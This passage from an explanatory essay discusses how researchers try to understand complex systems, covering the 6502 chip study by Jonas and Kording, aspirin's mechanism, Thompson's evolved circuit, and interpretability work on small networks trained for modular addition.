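Next, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to the brain. They did not literally remove a transistor but forced it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw a game's first image. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors, about 45 percent, had no effect on any game, and 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These published figures add up to 3,511, so one of them is off by one.)

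No transistor is specific to a game, so none of the 186 is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Transistors perform simple functions such as adding, and a game fails if it needs one of those functions while starting up. Suppose only one of the tested games used the 6502's decimal arithmetic, a mode in which each byte holds two decimal digits. Breaking that circuit would stop only that game in the test, but it would stop any other game that used decimals. The test also recorded only whether an image appeared. If a fault turned 6 + 7 into 9, looking at the sum would reveal much more about a carry wire than looking at the screen.

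Disabling every part in turn did not fix this when Jonas and Kording tried it. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) uses their study to question the assumption that enough single changes will reveal the causes of a behaviour. Damage in one place can have effects throughout a network, even in places with no direct connection to it.

For their next methods, Jonas and Kording recorded the undamaged chip. They counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a "spike", like the electrical pulse of a neuron, and compared the number of spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to brightness, becoming most active at a particular level, as neurons in the visual part of the brain do. But none of the five examples they examined had a direct role in setting the brightness. Different stages of the game probably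 use different instructions and show different images, so activity and brightness vary together.

They also looked at the activity of 64 transistors at once. Most pairs had little or no correlation, but the transistors did not switch independently. Mixing up the recordings greatly changed how often many transistors switched together, which would not have happened if they were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups in the brain, and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip produced this pattern even though its parts interact in a very simple way.

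When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within regions of the chip, they got waves that looked much like brain waves, with rhythms that varied by region. Some neuroscientists take similar patterns in the brain as clues to how regions communicate, but in the chip they are by-products of the computation.

They also tested for Granger causality between regions. Signal A Granger-causes signal B if the past values of both predict B better than B's past values alone. The method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator and that the decoder affects the status flags. But it also found communication between two independent parts of the decoder for Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers for Pitfall. Someone who did not already know the chip could not have told which findings were true.

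Finally, the researchers applied non-negative matrix factorisation to recordings of all 3,510 transistors. This technique approximates the activity of many parts as a mixture of a few patterns. They chose six patterns because this number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals known to be important. Some patterns matched the two phases of the clock, and one matched the signal that switches the chip between reading memory and writing to it. The chip needs these signals, but they explain little about how it carries out an instruction. The technique can also only add patterns together, although transistors combine signals in other ways, and it cannot find parts within parts. The researchers could recognise the patterns only because they had the list of 25 signals, which a neuroscientist studying a brain would not have.

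### Objections and replies

Critics disagreed about why the methods had failed. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues blame the lack of a hypothesis about behaviour. They argue that ten seconds of a game nobody is playing is hardly behaviour, and that even a full recording of a person's game would not have helped, because it contains endless patterns and nothing to indicate which ones matter. An engineer copying the machine would first list what the game requires, such as the positions and colours of the characters, the scores and the responses to the joystick, and then ask how the chip meets those requirements. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also concludes that the study lacked a theory, not data.

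Jonas largely agreed. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), an online session where readers questioned both researchers, he called behaviour "absolutely crucial" and praised the paper by Krakauer and colleagues. He and Kording had written in the study that better theories would have helped, because someone who knew that chips contain adders could have searched for one. Nobody played the games in the study, partly because the simulation was too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls.

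Starting from the game would help less than Krakauer and colleagues suggest. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the program on the cartridge, and the 6502 runs any program written in its instructions. A perfect analysis of the game would explain that program without showing that the chip fetches and decodes instructions, because a different chip could have run an equivalent game. A researcher would also need the idea of a general-purpose machine that follows stored instructions, which is best learned from the theory of computing.

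According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected that a chip is not a brain, because brains vary in their responses, have backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn. A chip's hardware is separate from its software, but in the brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". We should therefore not expect methods that suit one to suit the other.

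Jonas and Kording replied that most of these differences should make the chip easier to study. It is small, it does the same thing every time, it has one type of transistor, and researchers can record or change anything in it. They asked why methods that fail on a simple processor should work on a brain.

The reply is strong but incomplete, because an easier system may still be a poor match for a particular method. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, contrasts the chip with a study of zebrafish larvae. When researchers destroyed small groups of neurons active during swimming, the fish usually swam differently but didn't stop. Such gradual changes may be more informative than whether a game starts or crashes. But Jonas pointed out that damaged brains reorganise and recover, which makes the effects of damage harder to interpret than in a chip.

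Benster also proposes a better experiment, in which researchers would set the voltages on a single transistor and record its output, then do the same for a handful of transistors to find gates, and then for larger circuits. This would work well on a part with known boundaries. A one-column adder has three inputs, so eight tests describe it completely. The whole eight-column adder has 17 inputs (eight digits from each number and the first carry), so it needs 131,072 tests, which a computer can run easily. It is harder to know which 17 of the chip's thousands of wires to control. Benster adds that nobody knows whether the brain can be divided into such modules.

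Michael Lewicki, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to understand a chip does not mean that a whole field will fail to understand the brain after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. Jonas and Kording concluded only that neuroscientists would not understand a microprocessor with the approaches they were using at the time. They called for experiments that isolate one computation, for example by controlling exactly which instructions the chip runs, and for methods that search for layers.

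### What the experiment means for neural networks

Researchers have complete access to neural networks, as Jonas and Kording had to the chip, but that access has not been enough to explain the networks either. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that interpretability research has many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework for them.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns against two mistakes that the chip experiments illustrate. The first is to assume that a network uses information because a researcher can read it from the activations. The network may not use it, just as the activity of some transistors was related to brightness without controlling it. The second is to assume that showing a part is necessary also shows what it does, which was not true of the 186 transistors.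 Hu and colleagues advise researchers to propose a specific operation for a part, then predict which quantities should change when they disturb it and which should not. For the twos column's carry wire, we predicted that holding it at 0 would spoil 6 + 7 and leave 4 + 1 correct. Seeing both results would be good evidence that the wire carries a digit between columns.

The 6502 has a short layered explanation, which the methods missed, but nobody knows whether a large network has one. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suspect that it may not. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but training then sets the values of millions of parameters. Three rules of strategy are enough to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, whereas centuries of instruction books have not reduced Go strategy to a short list. Researchers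 trying to shrink networks that recognise photographs had trouble getting below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that neural networks are hard to explain because they learn facts about the world that don't follow from any principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. They therefore recommend studying how a network learns, which takes a few pages to describe, rather than what it has learned.

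They also argue that a trained network or a brain can't be summarised by a few quantities such as temperature, as a gas can, because gas atoms are interchangeable while each brain cell may be unique. But the 6502 has a compact description even though its parts aren't interchangeable. Its transistors have different roles depending on where they are, so averages reveal little about it, but it can be described in terms of gates and adders. The argument about the world is harder to answer. The chip is easy to describe partly because Donkey Kong is on a separate cartridge, while a network's parameters contain both its procedures and its facts. Even so, the list of facts could be long while the account of how the network looks them up and combines them is short.

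### Where the layers leak

Each layer of a chip can be understood separately only as long as the layer below works as specified, and a specification omits some behavior. The 6502's manual defined 151 of the 256 possible values of an instruction byte. The other 105 had effects too, because the decoder still switched on any control wires that matched their bit patterns. Programmers found that some of these codes did the work of two instructions and began to use them. Explaining these effects requires looking at the decoder's wiring. The 65C02 had a different decoder, so programs that relied on the undefined codes could fail on it.

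Gate delays can be ignored only if the clock is slow enough. If someone runs the chip too fast, a carry may not get through all eight columns before the next tick, and the sum can be wrong even though every gate works. A person who knew only the gates' truth tables could not explain the error.

Some leaks do not affect the answer. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It reports only "right" or "wrong", but it takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are correct. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the letters one by one, with at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, instead of searching about 209 billion possible passwords.

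The 6502's manual listed how many clock ticks each instruction takes, including the extra tick that some need when an address crosses from one 256-byte block of memory to the next. Timing is much less predictable on modern processors, which keep copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache and start early on the instructions they guess will come next. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, as its specification requires, but data that those instructions fetched can remain in the cache. Another program can time its own memory reads to infer what is in the cache, and sometimes work out a secret from that.

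In 2018 researchers disclosed two families of such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors that had been on sale for years. Engineers could explain the attacks by looking at the caches and guessing circuits they had designed. But nobody could have predicted the attacks from the instruction manual alone, because it described the results of instructions and not the traces they leave.

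## Aspirin and an evolved circuit: tools that worked before they were explained

People who design clocks and microprocessors can explain how they work, but the makers of large AI models cannot explain theirs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He contrasts AI with ordinary software such as a video game, in which a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there.

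In a footnote, Amodei accepts that people understand many systems, such as economies, snowflakes and developing brains, only in principle. These are not tools, so they don't count against a claim about technology. Medicines and engines might count against it, because people have sold and relied on them long before anyone could explain how they worked.

### Aspirin

Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, wanted a gentler version of salicylic acid, a rheumatism remedy that made his father vomit. According to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*, he made the first pure sample of aspirin in August 1897, and Bayer began selling it in 1899. Chemists knew the structure of the molecule, which has only 21 atoms, but not what it did in the body.

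Researchers later found that aspirin blocks several enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and proposed blocking one after another as the explanation for how it works. *The mechanism of action of aspirin* (Vane and Botting, 2003) describes why these theories failed. Most of the effects on enzymes required a higher concentration of aspirin than patients have in their blood. The drugs that blocked a given enzyme most strongly were not the ones that best reduced inflammation. Nobody could give a convincing reason why blocking any of these enzymes should relieve pain, fever and swelling, so the theories lacked the derivation that a full explanation needs.

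The British pharmacologist John Vane found aspirin's main mechanism while studying allergic reactions. He and Priscilla Piper pumped a salt solution through the lungs of guinea pigs, set off an allergic reaction, and ran the fluid over strips of animal tissue that contract in response to particular substances. They detected prostaglandins, which act like hormones, and an unknown substance that made a strip of rabbit artery contract but lost half its strength in about two minutes. Aspirin stopped the lungs from releasing the unknown substance and reduced the amount of prostaglandins.

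One weekend, while writing a review, Vane realised that the lungs had released far more prostaglandin than they contained at the start. They must have been making it during the experiment, so aspirin might be blocking its production. On Monday he broke open the cells of a guinea pig's lung and mixed the fluid with arachidonic acid, the fatty acid that the body turns into prostaglandins. He added different amounts of aspirin or one of two similar drugs, indomethacin and sodium salicylate, and measured the prostaglandin after 30 minutes at body temperature. The more of any drug he added, the less prostaglandin formed.

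Vane also tested morphine, hydrocortisone and an antihistamine, which had little or no effect on prostaglandin production. Morphine relieves pain and hydrocortisone reduces inflammation, so if they had also cut production, the result would not have explained anything specific to aspirin.

He published the experiment in 1971. In the same issue of the journal, two other researchers reported that an hour after three colleagues each swallowed 600 milligrams of aspirin, their blood platelets released much less prostaglandin. The new theory overcame the objections to the old ones, because ordinary doses were strong enough and there was already evidence that prostaglandins cause fever and inflammation. It also explained why aspirin can damage the stomach, since prostaglandins protect the stomach lining from acid. Vane shared the 1982 Nobel Prize in medicine.

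Biochemists then worked out the mechanism at the molecular level. In 1976 they isolated the enzyme, now called cyclooxygenase, or COX. Aspirin transfers a small group of atoms to one point on the enzyme, which blocks arachidonic acid from entering. The change is permanent, so the body has to make new enzyme before it can resume prostaglandin production.

Even this account is incomplete. Klessig, Tian and Choi (2016), in *Multiple Targets of Salicylic Acid and Its Derivatives in Plants and Animals*, point out that salicylic acid lacks the group of atoms that aspirin transfers and blocks COX only weakly, yet it has most of aspirin's effects. In Vane's own experiment, sodium salicylate was the least potent of the three drugs. The body turns aspirin into salicylic acid within minutes, and the salicylic acid stays in the blood for more than 12 hours. Researchers have proposed 15 other targets,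 but many respond only to doses that would probably be toxic. The theories before 1971 failed for much the same reason.

*Aspirin prevents metastasis by limiting platelet TXA2 suppression of T cell immunity* (Yang, Yamashita-Kanemaru and colleagues, 2025) adds to the explanation of how aspirin works. In mice, platelets release thromboxane A2, which restrains the immune cells that attack spreading cancer. Aspirin stops the platelets from making it. Thromboxane A2 is the then-unknown substance that had made the rabbit artery contract more than fifty years earlier. This finding doesn't settle whether aspirin should be used against cancer. *Platelets as regulators of anti-tumor immunity* reports that aspirin reduced recurrence in trials of patients with one genetic type of bowel cancer, while another recent trial found no significant benefit.

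People relied on aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, so using a tool without understanding it is not new. But Bayer's chemists understood the molecule they had made. They didn't know enough about the human body, which nobody designed, to explain the drug's effects. AI companies don't understand how their own products work internally, so aspirin is only a partial counterexample to Amodei's claim.

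The steam engine is a weaker example of a tool that worked before it was explained, because engineers always knew what its parts did. They could explain each stroke of Newcomen's engine of 1712, and James Watt later roughly doubled the fuel efficiency, but for a century nobody knew whether such improvements had a limit. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained in a book that people were still improving engines almost by chance. According to *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics* (Norton, 2022), that book founded the general theory of engine efficiency. In its modern form, the theory implies that an engine taking in heat at 100 °C and giving it off at 10 °C can turn at most 24 percent of that heat into work.

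### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) uses the title phrase for relying on an answer before anyone has the theory behind it. As with borrowed money, people get the benefit now and put off the work of understanding. Some of these debts last a long time. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Zittrain dates the repayment of aspirin's debt to 1995, not 1971. Biochemists worked out much of the detail between those dates, so the year depends on the level of explanation one asks for.

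Zittrain doesn't think all such debt is bad, and says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He worries that machine learning spreads the trial-and-error method of drug discovery to many other fields. Without a theory, people can't easily predict how a system will handle unusual cases. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image-recognition network classified it as guacamole with complete confidence.

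He also worries about systems that affect one another. With drugs, the number of possible interactions grows quickly. Twenty drugs can be paired in 190 ways, and there are more than a million ways to combine two or more of them. Zittrain's other example is a used biology book that two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011. Each day, one seller set its price at 99.83 percent of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059 percent of the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the lower one had reached roughly $1.7 million when a biologist noticed it. He could work out both rules from the prices, so interactions can cause trouble even when people understand each system. The cause would be much harder to find if nobody understood the systems.

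Zittrain's third concern is that companies own much of the data and many of the models, and may be satisfied with answers that work. Academics who want to find the theory behind those answers can't study models and data that companies keep private. He suggests that once a hidden model or data set is in wide enough public use, its owner should deposit a copy where researchers can examine it.

### A circuit that nobody designed

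A better test of Amodei's claim is a tool whose workings puzzled its maker. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes one. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used a chip that a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. Each cell in the chip's grid can act as any two-input logic gate and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Each cell took 18 binary digits to set, so a string of 1,800 digits specified a whole circuit. There are nearly 10⁵⁴² such strings.

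The circuit had to tell apart tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson provided no clock or other components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than 5 billionths of a second, so one cycle of the lower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long as a cell's reaction. Many people thought the task was impossible.

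Thompson left the design to an evolutionary search. A computer created 50 random strings, loaded each into the chip in turn, and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score depended on how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It bred the other 49 from parents chosen with a preference for high scorers. It often spliced two parents together, and it flipped two or three digits at random in each new string.

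The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied the input tone to its output. The last unwanted spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson took his final circuit from generation 5,000. At five seconds per test, running 50 circuits per generation for 5,000 generations took about two weeks, while he worked on something else. Earlier attempts had failed because the scoring covered only whether the output was high or low, which gave no credit for small improvements.

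To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson had a program fix cells at a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and leave each one fixed if the circuit still worked as well. The circuit needed only 32 cells. He also traced every connected path by which a cell could affect the output, and some of the 32 had no such path. Fixing the output of one of them badly damaged performance, even though that output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields.

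The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C the chip had experienced during the search. When Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, the output began to flicker on the higher tone. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, it flickered on the lower one. The same string scored about 7 percent lower when loaded into a different area of the chip, and it also did worse on another chip of the same model. After 100 more generations in the new area, the search had found a circuit that worked perfectly there.

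### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to work out how the circuit told the tones apart. They began by drawing it as if each cell were an ordinary logic gate. This could not fully describe the circuit, because it had feedback loops with no clock to control them, which digital designers avoid. But they could see from the drawing that the circuit had three parts. When the input is high, gates in the first two parts block their loops, and all the gates there settle within 20 billionths of a second. The third part holds the output steady.

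They then found that the circuit responds to the length of a single pulse. The input stays high for 500 millionths of a second at a time in the lower tone and 50 millionths in the higher tone. The output settles on the correct value within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends. The two researchers were astonished that the circuit does nothing during the pulse. Its power consumption fell to the idle level, and they could not detect a signal moving in any of the loops.

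The researchers got a clue from an early ancestor of the circuit, whose output oscillated after each pulse at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had been. In the final circuit, the first part oscillates in a similar way once the pulse ends, and the other two parts convert the difference into a steady high or low output. This depends on precise delays in the signals between the parts. The cells with no path to the output are on or next to the route of those signals, and they change the delays slightly. When the researchers varied the delays in a simulation, they saw much the same faults as when they interfered with the cells.

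They never found out how the length of the pulse affects the oscillation when the circuit is idle in between. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip. Neither a full simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. In terms of the six requirements, they had the purpose, the parts and most of a derivation, but did not know why the first part behaves as the derivation assumes. They could still conclude that the circuit is very unlikely to fail suddenly after working well for a long time, because every high pulse resets all the gates.

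Thompson's circuit is a precedent for the problem Amodei describes, and it came 29 years before his essay. Thompson had chosen the task, the chip and the scoring rule, and he could read all 1,800 digits, but he still could not say how the circuit worked. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Layzell and another researcher, Jon Bird, also had difficulty explaining the oscillators they had evolved. But these were laboratory experiments, and no one depended on them.

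### Why a search leaves no reasons

Engineers usually keep a circuit manageable by building it in layers from weakly linked parts, as in the 6502 processor. Thompson points out that to design his evolved circuit on paper, without these restrictions, he would have had to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once.

When engineers design in layers, they can later give reasons for their choices. For example, an engineer can explain that the 6502's clock speed is limited because a carry needs time to pass through eight columns. The only reason anyone can give for a cell's setting in Thompson's circuit is that circuits with that setting scored well. The search program tested each circuit's results, regardless of how the circuit achieved them. If a stray electrical effect raised the score, the program kept it, even though no one had listed that effect as something a circuit could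 use.

The program does leave a history, which Thompson and Layzell used to find the ancestor that first responded to the tones, but finding it did not explain the ability. The ancestor's immediate predecessor could not tell the tones apart, yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. They differed only in details such as where a cell got a signal that its gate ignored.

People can also forget why a system was designed the way it was. Zittrain describes banks that still run programs in COBOL, a language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach, with phone apps and other banks' systems attached. In 2012 a routine update at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments, and the bank took days to fix the problem. But somebody once had a reason for each piece of those programs, and a patient engineer can often recover it. A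 setting produced by a search may have no reason behind it beyond its effect on the score.

Neural networks also get their parameters from an automatic search, but training uses calculus to choose each change, whereas Thompson's program made changes at random. Unlike his circuit, neural networks don't depend on the electrical quirks of a particular chip, because they run on ordinary digital hardware, where small voltage errors do not build up. Researchers therefore don't have to look for stray charge in the chip to explain a network, but they still have to make sense of its billions of parameters.

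### What is new about AI

Wheat breeding is an older and more important precedent than Thompson's circuit. For thousands of years, farmers bred wheat by sowing seed from the best plants, with no knowledge of genes. Breeding is also a search that keeps whatever does well, and whole societies depended on the result. Breeders started with a plant that already worked, whereas a neural network starts with random numbers. Still, if Amodei meant that people had never before relied on something they had shaped but could not explain, he was wrong. His claim is easier to defend if he meant that the combination is new: companies build a machine from scratch, cannot explain its procedure, and sell it for almost any task that involves language.

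Whether people can trust a tool without an explanation depends more on how many tasks it has than on how many people use it. Aspirin is the most widely used drug in the world, but doctors give it for a short list of conditions, and a trial can measure its effect on each. Patients had good evidence that it worked long before it was explained in 1971. VandeHei and Allen report that AI companies say people don't need to understand a technology fully to trust it, and aspirin partly supports them. But a language model accepts any text, so no trial can cover every request. Amodei notes that the only way to discover a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, is to try it. He adds that the law rules out opaque models for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, which lenders must be able to explain.

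AI also changes much faster. The aspirin that Vane tested in 1971 was the same molecule that Bayer had sold in 1899, so researchers had 72 years to study it. Amodei writes of a "constant deluge of model releases". He would bet strongly that interpretability will be able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced models within five to ten years, but he fears that AI may become too powerful before then. Even if explaining a model took a tenth as long as explaining aspirin, it would take about seven years, and by then the explanation would be useful mainly if it also applied to the model's successors.

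## A small network trained to do modular addition

A language model has too many parts to explain all at once, so some researchers start with much smaller networks trained on tasks that people already understand. The best-known of these networks does addition modulo 113, which means it adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. This works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12.

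Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how the network does this. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with only one layer of four attention heads, followed by 512 neurons. The input is the two numbers and an equals sign. The network first looks up a list of 128 learned values for each number, called the number's embedding. Finally, it scores each of the 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score. These sizes imply about 227,000 parameters.

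### From memorising to generalising

The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network had memorised them but still did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs hardly changed for thousands more passes, then rose to nearly 100 percent at around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

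Memorised answers don't help with pairs that were not memorised, so by the end of training the network had to contain some general procedure for adding. Nanda and colleagues set out to find it.

### Addition by rotation

The procedure turns numbers into angles. In the simplest version, the number a becomes a/113 of a full turn, so 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3 degrees. These add up to 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37. Dropping the full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113 from 150.

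The network can also take larger steps around the circle. At frequency k, it represents the number a as k × a/113 of a turn, or 2πka/113 radians, where a full turn is 2π radians.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates for the sum of two angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

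sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 100 and 50 at k = 1, the first identity gives 0.750 × (−0.935) − (−0.662) × 0.354, or about −0.47, which is the cosine of 117.9 degrees.

The network then compares this angle with the angle z of each possible answer c, using a third identity:

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

Since cos z and sin z are fixed for each answer, they can be weights, and an ordinary weighted sum is enough for this step. The resulting score for answer c is

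cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest a cosine can be. But at k = 1 the neighbouring answer, 38, scores about 0.9985, only 0.0015 less. The network's probabilities depend on the gaps between scores, so it would have to multiply all the scores by about 3,000 to make 37 a hundred times as probable as 38.

The network solved this problem by adding up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, some of the scores for 100 + 50 are:

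| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone barely separates 37 from 45, but frequency 35 separates them easily. Only at the right answer, 37, do all the waves peak. The best wrong answers, 53 and 21, score 2.41 lower, so doubling the scores is enough to make 37 more than a hundred times as probable as either. The real network gives the five frequencies somewhat different weights but works the same way.

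### The evidence for the procedure

Nanda and colleagues first analyzed the weights with the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves and measures the size of each. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size in the embedding, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

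The activations showed the same waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85 percent of the variation in activation. The multiplications seemed to happen partly in the neurons and partly in two of the attention heads. A sum of five cosines like the one above accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the final scores.

The researchers then removed individual frequencies from the scores. The error rose sharply when they removed any one of the five key frequencies, and removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the key frequencies, the error fell by 70 percent, so the rest had been noise. They also replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, which raised the error by 3 percent and didn't affect accuracy. When they instead deleted from the activations everything that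 the ten patterns of weights pick up, the error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

These interventions are more informative than switching off a 6502's transistors one by one, because the researchers had a specific procedure in mind and knew which changes should matter. Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, used the same procedure with three or four frequencies each, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network. The account is still approximate, and some researchers hold explanations of even smaller networks to stricter numerical standards.

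Knowing the key frequencies also helped explain the delayed jump. The researchers repeated the removals on copies of the network saved earlier in training. Up to about 1,400 passes, the network did not use the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on them, but its test results stayed poor because the memorised answers still interfered with the new procedure.

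The training program also shrank all the parameters slightly at every step, a common technique called weight decay. The rotation procedure needs smaller parameters than memorising does, so weight decay pushed the network towards it and, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, removed what the network had memorised. The test results then jumped. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar restraint never made this jump, and networks with enough training data improved on the training and test pairs at the same time. But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a jump would come.

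Their success depended on looking for the right kind of pattern. A network can look unreadable simply because nobody has put the numbers in the right order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a similar network that multiplies modulo 113 instead of adding. Earlier researchers had found that it seemed to use every frequency at once, and took this as a sign of a different and less readable procedure. However, every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴, and 3⁸ leaves a remainder of 7, so 81 × 7 leaves the same remainder as 3¹², which is 2. When the researchers ordered the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding the exponents.

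### Clock and pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks add in a different way. They named the rotation procedure the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". Their networks worked modulo 59, but the idea is easiest to see on an ordinary clock face.

The pizza procedure also places the numbers on a circle, but it finds the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock face, and the midpoint of every pair with that sum lies on the line between 2 and 8. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and these lines divide the face into slices like a pizza.

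Finding a midpoint takes only addition, so the network does not have to multiply sines and cosines. It must also treat opposite directions as the same, which it can do by taking absolute values. Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of x. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and the two outputs are added together.

The procedure has a weakness. The numbers 5 and 11 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the exact centre, where all the lines cross, and it gives no clue to the answer. The score contains an extra factor that reflects this:

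|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, as a fraction of the radius. It shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. In a network that worked modulo 113 and used only k = 1, the right answer for 100 and 50 would score 0.18 instead of 1.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer whose attention heads they had fixed to give every position equal weight. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for 75 percent. The network answered 33 percent of the questions correctly with one circle and 91 percent with three, because pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A standard transformer, whose attention could vary, fitted the clock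 formula better.

Both networks were perfectly accurate, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention of intermediate strength. Networks were more likely to use the clock algorithm if their attention was stronger, and the pizza algorithm if their layers were wider. Some seemed to use a mixture. Of the transformers that solved the task, only about a third of those with one layer placed the numbers on circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left a detailed analysis of these for later.

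### One procedure or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza procedures are two versions of a single, more abstract procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits one remainder problem into several smaller ones. If networks this simple can learn unrelated procedures for the same task, researchers might have to start again with every new model.

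The answer to 100 + 50 modulo 91 can be worked out from the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13, because 91 is 7 × 13. The sum, 150, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so the answer must be 3, 10, 17 or another number in that series. It leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 13, so the answer must also be one of 7, 20, 33 and so on. The only number below 91 in both series is 59.

This does not work for 113, which is prime, but each frequency in the network provides a rough substitute. At k = 14, answers that are 8 apart get similar scores, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of 113. The high-scoring answers are 37 and its neighbours in steps of 8, such as 29 and 45. At k = 35 the steps are 42, so 79 and 108 score almost as high as 37. Only 37 scores high at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that first-layer neurons in all the types of network they studied respond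 to approximate series like these.

Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so increasing the modulus from 100 to 10,000 would only double the number of frequencies. Their experiments with a wide range of moduli agreed. A one-layer network without a learned embedding uses every possible frequency, but adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful. They could not explain why this happens, although they could produce the change at will.

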